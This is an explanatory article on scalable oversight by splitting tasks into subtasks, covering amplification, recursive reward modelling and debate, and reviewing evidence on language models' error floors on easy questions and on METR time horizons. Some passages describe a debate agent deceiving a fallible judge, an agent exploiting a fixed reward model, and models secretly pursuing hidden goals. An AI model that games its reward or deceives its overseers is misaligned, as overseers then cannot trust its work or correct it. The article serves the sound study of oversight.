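# Language model errors, task difficulty and oversight by decomposition

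## Supervising large tasks by splitting them into small ones

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that seeks ways for a weaker supervisor to judge the work of a more capable AI system. The supervisor may be a person or a smaller model that people already trust. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal as protocols that "enable a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger system", and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the same field amplified oversight. The problem matters most in training, because developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and a person who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will reward both.

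Several of the best-known proposals split the work into pieces small enough for the supervisor to handle, resolve each piece, and combine the results. Whether this works depends heavily on how often people and models get small pieces right.

### A code change too large to read

Code review is an everyday case: programmers submit changes to shared software as pull requests, and a colleague reads each one before it is merged. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that pull requests at Salesforce, a business software company, regularly grew past 20 files and 1,000 changed lines once AI tools sped up coding. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output. AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's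 load about doubled. Approvals without any comment also roughly doubled. The company kept pace by having work bypass human review. Merged changes grew 1.8-fold and reversals of them only 1.4-fold, which doesn't suggest a surge in bad code, though reversals only reflect mistakes that somebody noticed.

Another AI can do the reading, but somebody still has to decide whether the AI reviewer is right. The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI review solves the volume problem, although heavy volume may lead teams to adopt AI review, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

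Now suppose the reviewer splits the question. The top claim, "this change is safe to merge", is split into three smaller claims: every new database query handles users' input safely, nothing else in the program still calls the function that the change deletes, and the new tests would fail if the new feature broke. The claim about queries is split again into eight, one for each query, which gives a tree with ten leaves. A leaf is a subtask or subclaim that someone answers or judges directly instead of splitting it further. The aggregator is the rule that combines the answers to subtasks into an answer to the whole. Here the rule is "all must be true" at both levels, but other questions might need a majority or a weighing of drawbacks. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer or claim is right, here an engineer who looks at one query a few lines long.

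*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) formalizes this picture. Let $L(x)$ be the correct yes-or-no answer to a question $x$, and let $y_1, \dots, y_q$ be its subquestions. The aggregator first accepts or rejects the proposed split. If it accepts and every subanswer $z_i$ equals the correct answer $L(y_i)$, its output must equal $L(x)$. A tree that splits $q$ ways at each of $d$ levels can have $q^d$ leaves, so splitting ten ways at each of three levels can produce 1,000 leaves to check.

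The guarantee holds only if every subanswer is right. If even one is wrong, the definition does not constrain the output. In the code example, one false alarm about a harmless query blocks a good change, and one overlooked flaw lets a bad change through.

### Four schemes

Factored cognition is the most general form of the idea. The non-profit Ought presented its project under that name in 2018. *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes to answer a question but may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies also have fifteen minutes each, but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If each copy gets 100 assistants of its own, the second layer holds 10,000 workers. The hypothesis is that difficult problems can be solved through "small and mostly context-free contributions from individual agents" who never see the whole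 problem. Each worker splits their question and combines the answers that come back, except those at the bottom, who answer theirs directly. Whoever asked a subquestion, rather than a separate judge, decides how to use the answer. A model trained on the record of these steps learns to imitate what people do in their narrow contexts, and developers can then apply the learned behaviour repeatedly.

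Iterated amplification turns this into a training loop. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a human expert receives a question, puts a series of subquestions to copies of the current model, and uses the replies to write an answer. The model then learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict that answer directly from the question. At the start the model answers at random, so the human can only answer questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the human can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns in turn. To save the human's time, a second model learns to imitate how the human splits questions and combines the replies. Nobody grades the answers against an outside standard. If the task is to compare two designs for a transit system, the design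 that counts as better is the one the human favors after weighing the subanswers about cost, usefulness and risk.

Recursive reward modelling splits up the evaluation of a task rather than the task itself. In plain reward modelling, a user gives feedback on what an agent does, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns by trial and error to get a higher predicted score, which is a form of reinforcement learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) extends this by having the user evaluate agent $A_k$ with the help of agent $A_{k-1}$, which was trained in the same way on a narrower task. The paper's example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose.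 The user decides which aspects to delegate and combines the assistants' reports into an overall evaluation, which is used to train the novel-writing agent.

In debate, the AI systems split the task themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and winning is the only reward used to train the agents. Each reply narrows the dispute. If Alice claims that the code change is safe, Bob might object that the sixth query passes raw user input to the database. Alice might answer that an earlier function cleans the input, and the judge then reads only that function. The judge never sees the other leaves, so a debate can avoid the $q^d$ work of checking everything. Similarly,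 a dispute over how many primes lie below $2^n$ comes down to testing a single number after about $n$ halvings of the range.

The schemes are closely related. Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modelling an instance of iterated amplification, and Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better. There is also little evidence that the schemes work. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), nobody had yet evaluated iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling on realistic tasks, and debate had helped judges mainly when the AI knew something they did not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites debate's theoretical properties as grounds for hope. Because the case for these schemes rests so heavily on argument, its premises need close examination.

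### The premise, in four parts

The original statements of the premise are short. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person can pick out the "clear smaller components" of a task and "can do very small instances of the task", such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". For debate the central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Each of these packs together things that could fail separately:

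1. Someone, human or AI, can split the task so that right answers to the pieces settle the whole.
2. Each leaf is easier than the whole.
3. People or models answer and judge the easier leaves with few errors.
4. The errors that remain do not coincide, and an adversary cannot seek them out.

The first two are claims about tasks and the last two are claims about errors. The sections that follow test the claims about errors.

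Factored cognition depends most on a clean split, because each worker sees so little. A change in one file can break something that another file relies on, and a worker who holds only one of the files will miss it. In OpenAI's example, the task of defending a network divides into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and nobody can do the last part without knowing about the others. Amplification depends less on a clean split. Christiano and colleagues point out that the collaboration need not be efficient, since ten copies that do "10% better" than one still provide something to learn from. In recursive reward modelling, the split of the evaluation must be exhaustive, because the agent may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. Debate doesn't require a human who knows how to find good subquestions, but it does require a judge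 who can follow how the pieces combine, and Irving and colleagues were unsure that this works when the evidence does not simply add up.

The common objection that some tasks are serial by nature applies mainly to people working at the same time. *AGISF Week 4*, notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, gives the example of sorting a list, which takes at least log(*n*) sequential steps however many workers help. The objection matters little for amplification, where one copy can start after another has finished. Lost context is a harder problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that subtasks may be under-specified or missing context, and says it is still an open question which tasks can be usefully split.

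The requirement that subtasks be easier than the whole task matters most for amplification and recursive reward modelling, which build up from easier tasks to harder ones. If an assistant's task is as hard as the one it helps to evaluate, these methods cannot move on to harder tasks. Leike and colleagues concede that checking a bare yes or no can be as hard as producing it, and suggest asking for an explanation as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a more difficult case. If the large question is whether a new model secretly pursues goals of its own, one subtask might be to judge how much an experiment on another model, built to misbehave, bears on that question. Experts may still disagree about this smaller subtask. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting remains useful as long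 as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how far alignment research meets that condition.

Even where splitting makes tasks easier, models may still make too many errors on them. With 1,000 leaves and one error per 1,000 judgements, the tree contains one wrong leaf on average, and under the rule "all must be true" a single wrong leaf can flip the verdict. The assumption of few errors can fail in two different ways. Models might err on easy tasks as often as on hard ones, which would remove most of the reason to split anything. Or errors might fall as tasks get easier until they reach an error floor, the rate that remains on the easiest tasks of a given kind. Splitting can still help a lot when there is an error floor, but the floor limits how big a tree can grow before somebody has to deal with the leftover mistakes. Evidence for a floor therefore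 doesn't show that difficulty has no effect on errors.

All four schemes depend on accurate answers at the leaves, the questions at the bottom of the tree, and the founding papers mostly built that accuracy into their setups. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a hand-coded algorithm replaced the human, and every leaf question returned the correct answer automatically. The main theorem in *AI safety via debate* covers any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of computer memory, but its judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, now write that current protocols assume "a single human can provide a clear and correct judgement for each subtask". Leike and colleagues had already raised the issue in 2018, listing "whether errors accumulate" from one agent to the next as an important open question.

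The effect of the remaining errors depends on whether they are independent. The workers in amplification are copies of one model, so if one copy gets a question wrong, the others may well get it wrong too, and asking again will not help. Christiano and colleagues count it as an advantage that copies bring no office politics or conflicting incentives. If training goes as intended, this removes the risk of adversarial workers, but the copies still share blind spots. Shared errors are also a danger when a person recombines results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each offering evidence that the next model is safe. The evidence looks overwhelming if the papers are treated as independent, but if they all rest on the same unproven framework, together they may be little stronger than a single paper.

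In recursive reward modelling, reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards whatever the evaluation scores highly, so training also acts as a search for the evaluation's weak spots. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which an agent was trained against a fixed reward model, and over time the predicted score rose while the real game score collapsed.

Debate goes further and rewards one participant for beating the other in front of a fallible judge. A judge who is right about nearly every leaf can still be fooled by a debater who picks one the judge gets wrong, unless the opponent can expose the trick. A small example comes from the first experiment of Irving and colleagues, who trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It reached 59.4% accuracy when the pixels were random. An honest agent and a lying agent then each committed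 to a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels had been spread fairly widely over the digits, but the lies that still succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, where it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that agents could reveal only nonzero pixels, which meant the honest agent could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have been white.

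## What difficulty is and what it means for errors to track it

Whether models err less on easier tasks depends on how researchers measure difficulty. Researchers use several measures, which agree too poorly to be used interchangeably.

### Measures taken from people and from the task

The most direct measure of a question's difficulty is the share of people who fail it, which exam boards collect in field tests. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each tried by more than 300 medical students. The share depends on who takes the test, since most other people would fail a question that few medical students miss.

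Expert ratings of difficulty cost less to collect. Raters may mark a question easy, medium or hard, assign it a school grade, or classify the kind of thinking it needs, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument. These ratings are opinions, usually on a scale with few steps.

A third measure is the time a skilled person needs, which the research non-profit METR uses for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses it to define an AI's "time horizon", the length of task that the AI completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how the tasks are timed. Engineers typically make about four attempts at each of 228 tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It excludes failed attempts, so a task that many engineers fail can still count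 as short if the others finish quickly. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead. METR (2026) estimates that other timing conventions could shift its results by a factor of more than 1.25.

Counting the steps in a worked solution measures difficulty without test-takers. But the steps can differ in difficulty, since one may need only addition and another an insight. This limits the measure even for decomposition, which it seems to suit because it counts the pieces. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead uses written rubrics to rate how much a question demands, so the level does not depend on any particular group of people or models.

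### Difficulty estimated from models' own results

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from a table of who got what right. Researchers now put language models in the place of the students. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is

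$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is two units higher, it is 88%, and two units lower, 12%. A common extension multiplies the gap $\theta_m - \beta_i$ by a factor for each question, which is large when the question separates strong models from weak ones sharply. The Rasch model may look like a strong assumption, but Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show that it follows if a model's total score captures everything the answers reveal about its ability. People who rank models by average score usually take that for granted.

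With this measure, errors track difficulty by construction. The fit assigns a high $\beta_i$ to the questions that many models failed, so it is true by definition that those models fail more often where $\beta_i$ is high. Suppose 20 models answer 1,000 questions, and each has a 10% chance of failing any question. Chance alone produces about 122 questions that no model fails and about 133 that four or more models fail. The fit would rank the first group easiest and the second among the hardest. The errors of those 20 models would then rise with "difficulty", even though every question is equally hard and a new model with the same failure rate would fail about 10% of each group.

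Testing models that played no part in the fit avoids this circularity. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to the published results of thousands of models on six sets of questions and sorted each set into ten bins by difficulty. They then tested models from the Qwen3 family, which they had left out of the fit. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest, which means that different models tend to fail the same questions. This doesn't help much with decomposition, though, because whoever splits a task has to recognise an easy piece before thousands of models have tried it.

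Model-derived difficulty also hides the error floor. If models often fail a question that looks trivial to people, the fit moves it to the hard end, and the easy end stays clean. The formula itself leaves no room for a floor either, since the predicted error shrinks towards zero as ability pulls away from difficulty. (A less common four-parameter version does allow a ceiling below 100%.)

### How far the measures disagree

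Li and colleagues gave four exams to 21 models, estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers, and compared it with the difficulty recorded for students. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when the two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.13 on the medical exam, about 0.3 on two tests of reading and writing, and 0.39 on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test.

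Most of the disagreement is over questions that are hard for students but easy for models. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by over 90% of the models. The reverse was rare. Of the third that students found easiest, only 0% to 1.3%, depending on the exam, were solved by fewer than half the models. This is somewhat encouraging for decomposition, but the figure leaves out questions that, for example, 40% of the models fail, so it does not estimate the floor on model errors for easy questions.

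Kordi and colleagues compared their model-derived scores with school grade levels, expert ratings, text lengths and step counts. The best correlations were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Neither result generalised. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in the competition problems, and answer length had a correlation of −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is hard for models differs from what is hard for people. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because none of these measures records how often people fail. A school grade level, for instance, reflects when schools teach a topic rather than how many pupils get it wrong.

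Human time tracks model difficulty much better on software tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in model-derived difficulty across 170 of METR's tasks. One likely reason is that those tasks range from one second to 16 hours of human work (METR, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025), whereas the questions in a single exam all take a few minutes at most. Human time could separate tasks that take seconds from tasks that take hours and still be useless for ranking two short questions.

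Nguyen and Fithian found such a gap in METR's data. They fitted a curve rather than a straight line to the relation between human time and AI difficulty, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the pieces of a larger task behave like the separate tasks in METR's set, cutting half-hour tasks into two-minute ones would barely lower the chance of error on each piece, and there would be many more pieces.

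### Four questions in one

"Do errors track difficulty?" runs together four questions:

- Within one kind of task, does the error rate rise with difficulty?
- Does it also rise across kinds, so that two tasks of equal difficulty but different kinds have similar error rates?
- What is the error floor for a given kind?
- When a new model does better overall, do its errors also fall at the easy end?

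We learn very little about the floor from a yes to the first question. In the invented data below, a model answers 1,000 questions at each of five levels of difficulty. The last column shows the same data, but with no errors at the easiest level.

| Time a skilled person needs | Errors per 1,000 | Errors per 1,000, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 30 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 40 | 40 |
| 4 minutes | 100 | 100 |
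| 16 minutes | 300 | 300 |
| 1 hour | 600 | 600 |

The correlation between level and error rate is 0.92 with the 3% floor and 0.93 without it. These values are too close to tell the two models apart, yet the models would behave very differently at the bottom of a tree. With ten 15-second leaves and independent errors, as in the earlier code review example, the model with the floor gets at least one leaf wrong 26% of the time. The correlation also drops from 0.92 to 0.48 when it is computed over the 5,000 individual questions instead of the five averages, so a modest correlation in a published study does not by itself mean that difficulty matters little.

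Comparison across kinds of task matters because splitting a task changes its kind as well as its size. A reviewer who splits the claim "this change is safe to merge" gets a security judgement, a search through the code and a prediction about a test, rather than three smaller code reviews. Proposing the split and combining the answers are further kinds of work. An error curve measured on code reviews of different sizes does not measure errors on any of these tasks.

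There is little evidence that a single measure of difficulty works across kinds of task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026) found that human time was a weak predictor over a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

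Models' error rates differ even between kinds of question that people answer in seconds. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues removed faulty questions from parts of fifteen older benchmarks, or standard test sets, and counted the errors that 24 models of the time still made. The average error rate was 1.6% on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and 7.7% on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

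A model's average score can rise a lot without any improvement on the easiest tasks. If a new model halved the errors in the two hardest rows of the table, its total errors would fall by 42%, but the floor would still be 3%. Training experiments by Kordi and colleagues give some reason to expect this pattern. They trained seven models on one difficulty bin at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, and sometimes a model did worse than before training. Training on easy questions didn't consistently improve results over the whole range, and neither did training on hard ones. The models were fairly small and were trained only on example answers, so the experiments don't show what happens when developers train large models on all difficulties at once.

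### How many questions a low floor takes

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of a low error rate. Suppose a model answers $N$ questions drawn at random from one kind of task and gets none wrong. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

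The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. So answering 100 questions without a mistake is still compatible with a 3% error rate, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without a mistake. A single mistake raises the bound to about $4.7/N$, so the same claim then takes about 4,700 questions.

Few tests of easy material are that long. In the cleaned sets of Vendrow and colleagues, the three simplest arithmetic benchmarks have 421 questions in total, and eleven of the 24 models answered all of them correctly. The upper bound on the error rate for any one of those models is 0.7%, which would allow seven wrong leaves in a tree of 1,000. Even that bound is too optimistic for a model chosen because it scored perfectly. If all 24 models had a true error rate of 0.5%, about three of them would answer all 421 questions correctly by luck.

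Repeating the same questions does not make up for having too few of them. In METR's data, an AI attempts each task several times. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if these attempts were independent, all of an AI's attempts at a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Much of what decides success is specific to the pairing of AI and task, so a tenth attempt at a question adds far less information than a new question.

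### Wrong labels that look like a floor

All of this assumes that the answer key is right. One SVAMP question describes 14 bags with an equal number of cookies, 28 cookies in all, and asks how many bags there were. The key gave 2, so a model that correctly answered 14 would be marked wrong. On a test of easy questions, such mistakes in the key look the same as an error floor.

Vendrow and colleagues found 30 faulty items among 300 SVAMP questions, most of them ambiguous or contradictory rather than mislabelled. Faulty items accounted for 77% of models' apparent errors on SVAMP, 48% on GSM8K and 10% on the pronoun questions, so they explain most of the apparent error floor on some benchmarks but little of it on others. They can also distort model rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was corrected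 and second from the top afterwards.

The difficulty measure determines where bad items appear in the ranking. If people rate the questions, the one about the bags stays among the easy ones and raises the error floor. If the ratings come from models' results, the question is rated among the hardest, because nearly every good model is marked wrong on it.

Truong and colleagues used this kind of pattern to detect faulty questions. Under the Rasch model, test-takers who do well overall should be more likely to get any given question right, so a question is suspect if that relation is missing or reversed. On nine benchmarks, experts who checked the flagged questions confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. However, no single statistic flagged all 88 invalid questions among the 997 from GSM8K.

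Vendrow and colleagues instead inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. This misses questions where every model gave the same wrong answer as the key. Human checkers also make mistakes. On 100 questions that another team had already relabelled by hand, the two sets of labels differed once, because an expert on the other team had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. One mistake is too few to estimate a rate, but if one in 100 were typical, a test of 3,000 questions would contain about 30 wrong labels, while a model with a true error rate of 0.1% would make about three mistakes.

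## How error rates change from easy tasks to hard ones

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models on questions that ranged from trivial to nearly impossible for most people. They examined whether errors become more common as questions get harder, whether errors disappear on the easiest questions, and whether people notice the errors that remain. All of the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date. The two main findings still matter because they suggest different conclusions, and it is easy to remember only one of them.

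### Thirty-two models and five kinds of question

Ten of the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA family and twelve to BLOOM, an open scientific project. Seventeen were raw models, which had only learned to continue text. Developers had trained the other fifteen further, on instructions or human feedback, and Zhou and colleagues call these "shaped up". The questions came from five kinds of task, each with its own difficulty measure:

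| Task | Questions | Difficulty measure |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carry operations |
| Unscrambling a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | Obscurity of the city |
| Multiple-choice science, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | People's difficulty ratings |
| Transforming text, such as reformatting data or changing an agenda | 730 | Length of the texts and amount of change |

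A first human study put the five difficulty measures on one scale. Participants attempted some of the questions and estimated how hard they were. The researchers used these estimates to choose among possible measures, and then converted each measure to a score from 0 to 100, which represents a human estimate of the percentage of people who would fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling the letters of "acknowledgements" scored 97.

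The models received each question in 15 phrasings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. An automatic scorer labeled each answer correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals, excuses and text that doesn't answer the question.

### More errors on hard questions, but some on easy ones too

Zhou and colleagues ranked each task's questions by difficulty and divided them into 30 equal-sized bins. Correctness fell noticeably from the easy bins to the hard ones for all the models. Difficulty and correctness were highly correlated for every model and task except the BLOOM models on addition. People's sense of what is hard therefore helped predict where these models would fail.

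The GPT and LLaMA models did not reliably succeed on easy tasks. GPT models still made mistakes on the shortest anagrams, LLaMA models on the easiest science questions, and both families on the easiest city and text-transformation questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level of any task, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. The one exception was GPT-4's performance on science questions, which was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty.

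The two findings are compatible because errors can correlate strongly with difficulty even when a model makes some errors on easy tasks. The study also measured difficulty concordance, which is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Shaped-up models gave more correct answers than raw ones but had lower concordance. Their successes and failures were more mixed together, so users were less likely to find a range of questions where the model was safe to use.

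The lowest bin holds each task's easiest questions, which may still be hard. The paper's three example city questions have difficulty scores of 92, 93 and almost 100, meaning that people expected nearly everybody to fail them. Errors on the easiest city questions are therefore weak evidence of an error floor. Errors on the easiest anagrams are better evidence, since most people can unscramble three letters.

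Errors also depended on how a question was phrased. A model might fail "Add 3913 and 92" but answer "3913 + 92 =" correctly. Shaped-up models were less sensitive to phrasing, but some phrasings that worked well on hard questions led to more errors on easy ones, so choosing a phrasing by its overall score would not have eliminated errors on easy questions. None of the 32 models used external tools or the long step-by-step reasoning of later models, and Zhou and colleagues note that models that do may behave differently.

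They suspect this happens because developers optimise for total benchmark scores, which rise as much when a model solves another hard question as when it solves another easy one. Larger training sets may also contain more difficult material, which outweighs the simple examples.

### Wrong answers instead of no answer

An avoidant answer is much less dangerous to a decomposition scheme than a wrong one. If a leaf returns "I don't know", the aggregator can pass the question to somebody else, but nothing flags a wrong answer that looks sensible. In the 2024 study, raw models often produced text that didn't answer the question, while shaped-up models gave plausible wrong answers instead, and avoidance almost vanished with GPT-4. As questions got harder, errors became more frequent, while avoidance mostly stayed level or rose too slowly to offset the increase.

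In a second human study, participants saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous error is accepting a wrong output as correct. Zhou and colleagues found that this was rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to check; for example, anyone can compare the letters of a proposed word with those in the puzzle. On the other three tasks, people accepted wrong answers too often even when the question was easy. They could tell when a question was hard, but still frequently approved wrong answers to hard questions.

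The participants came from an online survey platform, and most were not experts. The study therefore provides limited evidence about graduate-level chemistry, where an engineer or scientist would do better. Lack of expertise explains less of the participants' errors on easy questions. For decomposition, the contrast between anagrams and the other tasks suggests that people can't necessarily check a leaf subtask just because it is small.

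### Predicting which questions a model will fail

Each of the five tasks in the 2024 study had its own difficulty measure, and only people's expectations connected them. Lexin Zhou, the study's first author, later led the work on the written rubrics mentioned earlier, which put questions from all kinds of task on common scales. The system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates every question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. GPT-4o applied the rubrics, and its ratings agreed well with five people's consensus ratings for a sample of questions.

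*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1. For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's 18 ratings and the odds of guessing right. They then paired questions the model had answered correctly with questions it had failed, and checked how often the predictor gave the correctly answered question the higher chance. It did so for 84% of pairs when it had seen other questions from the same tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

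That is good enough to be useful in a tree of subtasks, for instance to choose the riskiest leaves to send to a stronger judge. It would still miss many wrong leaves, especially because splitting a task tends to produce kinds of questions that no benchmark covers. The drop on new benchmarks was also largest for the reasoning models.

A single scale of difficulty isn't enough to explain error rates, because two tasks that demand the same amount of reasoning can have very different ones. A version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the harder half. Its error rate rose with difficulty across these math problems, but it scored only 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand less reasoning than the easier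 olympiad problems. According to the 2026 version of *General Scales*, this is because GPQA also demands specialist knowledge.

This model failed 9.5% of GSM8K problems, although its estimated reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5 and a typical GSM8K problem demands between 0 and 2. This looks like an error floor, but faulty questions may account for much of it. Vendrow and colleagues removed or relabeled 27 of the 300 GSM8K problems they examined.

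ADeLe is not well suited to measuring the floor. To see how success depends on one scale, the researchers keep only questions on which no other demand is higher, which leaves few or no questions at the lowest levels. In the results for natural science knowledge for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, no questions remained below level 2. The curve they fit through the remaining points approaches 100% success as demands fall, regardless of how the model would actually perform at those levels.

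### What failures on very easy tasks do to METR's curve

The same problem affects METR's time horizons, where it changes the published results. METR models the chance that an AI agent completes a task as a function of $t$, the time a skilled person needs:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, since $p = 1/2$ when $t = h$, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers separately for each agent. The horizon at any other success rate follows from solving for $t$:

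$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% success rate the bracket equals 1/4, and for 99% it equals 1/99. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes has an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 99% horizon of about one minute. A smaller $\beta$ flattens the curve and makes the 80% and 99% horizons much shorter.

The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. A few such failures are enough to flatten the fitted curve, according to a technical note METR published in March 2026. METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to make the observed results as probable as possible, so each failure adds a penalty of $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of failure that the curve predicted. The penalty is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ if the curve predicted 99.9% success, but only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$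 if it predicted 90%. Because the curve has only two parameters, flattening it at the easy end also changes it at the hard end, which makes the estimated 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short.

The effect is clearest for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time. METR changed the model's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, then fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other models' 50% horizons barely moved, probably because the test had plenty of tasks that were too long for them, which held the upper end of the curve in place.

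The treatment of a few failures on easy tasks would affect the 99% horizon much more than the 50% and 80% horizons. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, the formula implies a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, it implies almost four minutes, about twelve times as long. This matters for decomposition because the tasks at the bottom of a tree would have to be done reliably.

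METR gives this sensitivity as one reason it doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Broken tasks would also distort a 99% horizon more than they distort the 50% one. Estimating it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. By the $3/N$ bound from the previous section, showing that an agent fails fewer than 1% of tasks of a given length takes about 300 such tasks without a failure, but METR's whole collection has about 230 tasks of all lengths.

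Because the trends at 50% and 80% success rates have been so similar, METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to grow similarly. That expectation is reasonable if error rates keep falling as tasks get shorter. But if an agent fails at least 2% of the time however short the task is, it has no 99% horizon.

The data don't yet show whether such a floor exists. METR also tried a curve that levels off at 99.5% success instead of 100%, a figure loosely based on research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. This curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as the standard one. The task times are also uncertain. METR estimates that only 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so some failures on "five-minute" tasks may be failures on tasks that take a quarter of an hour.

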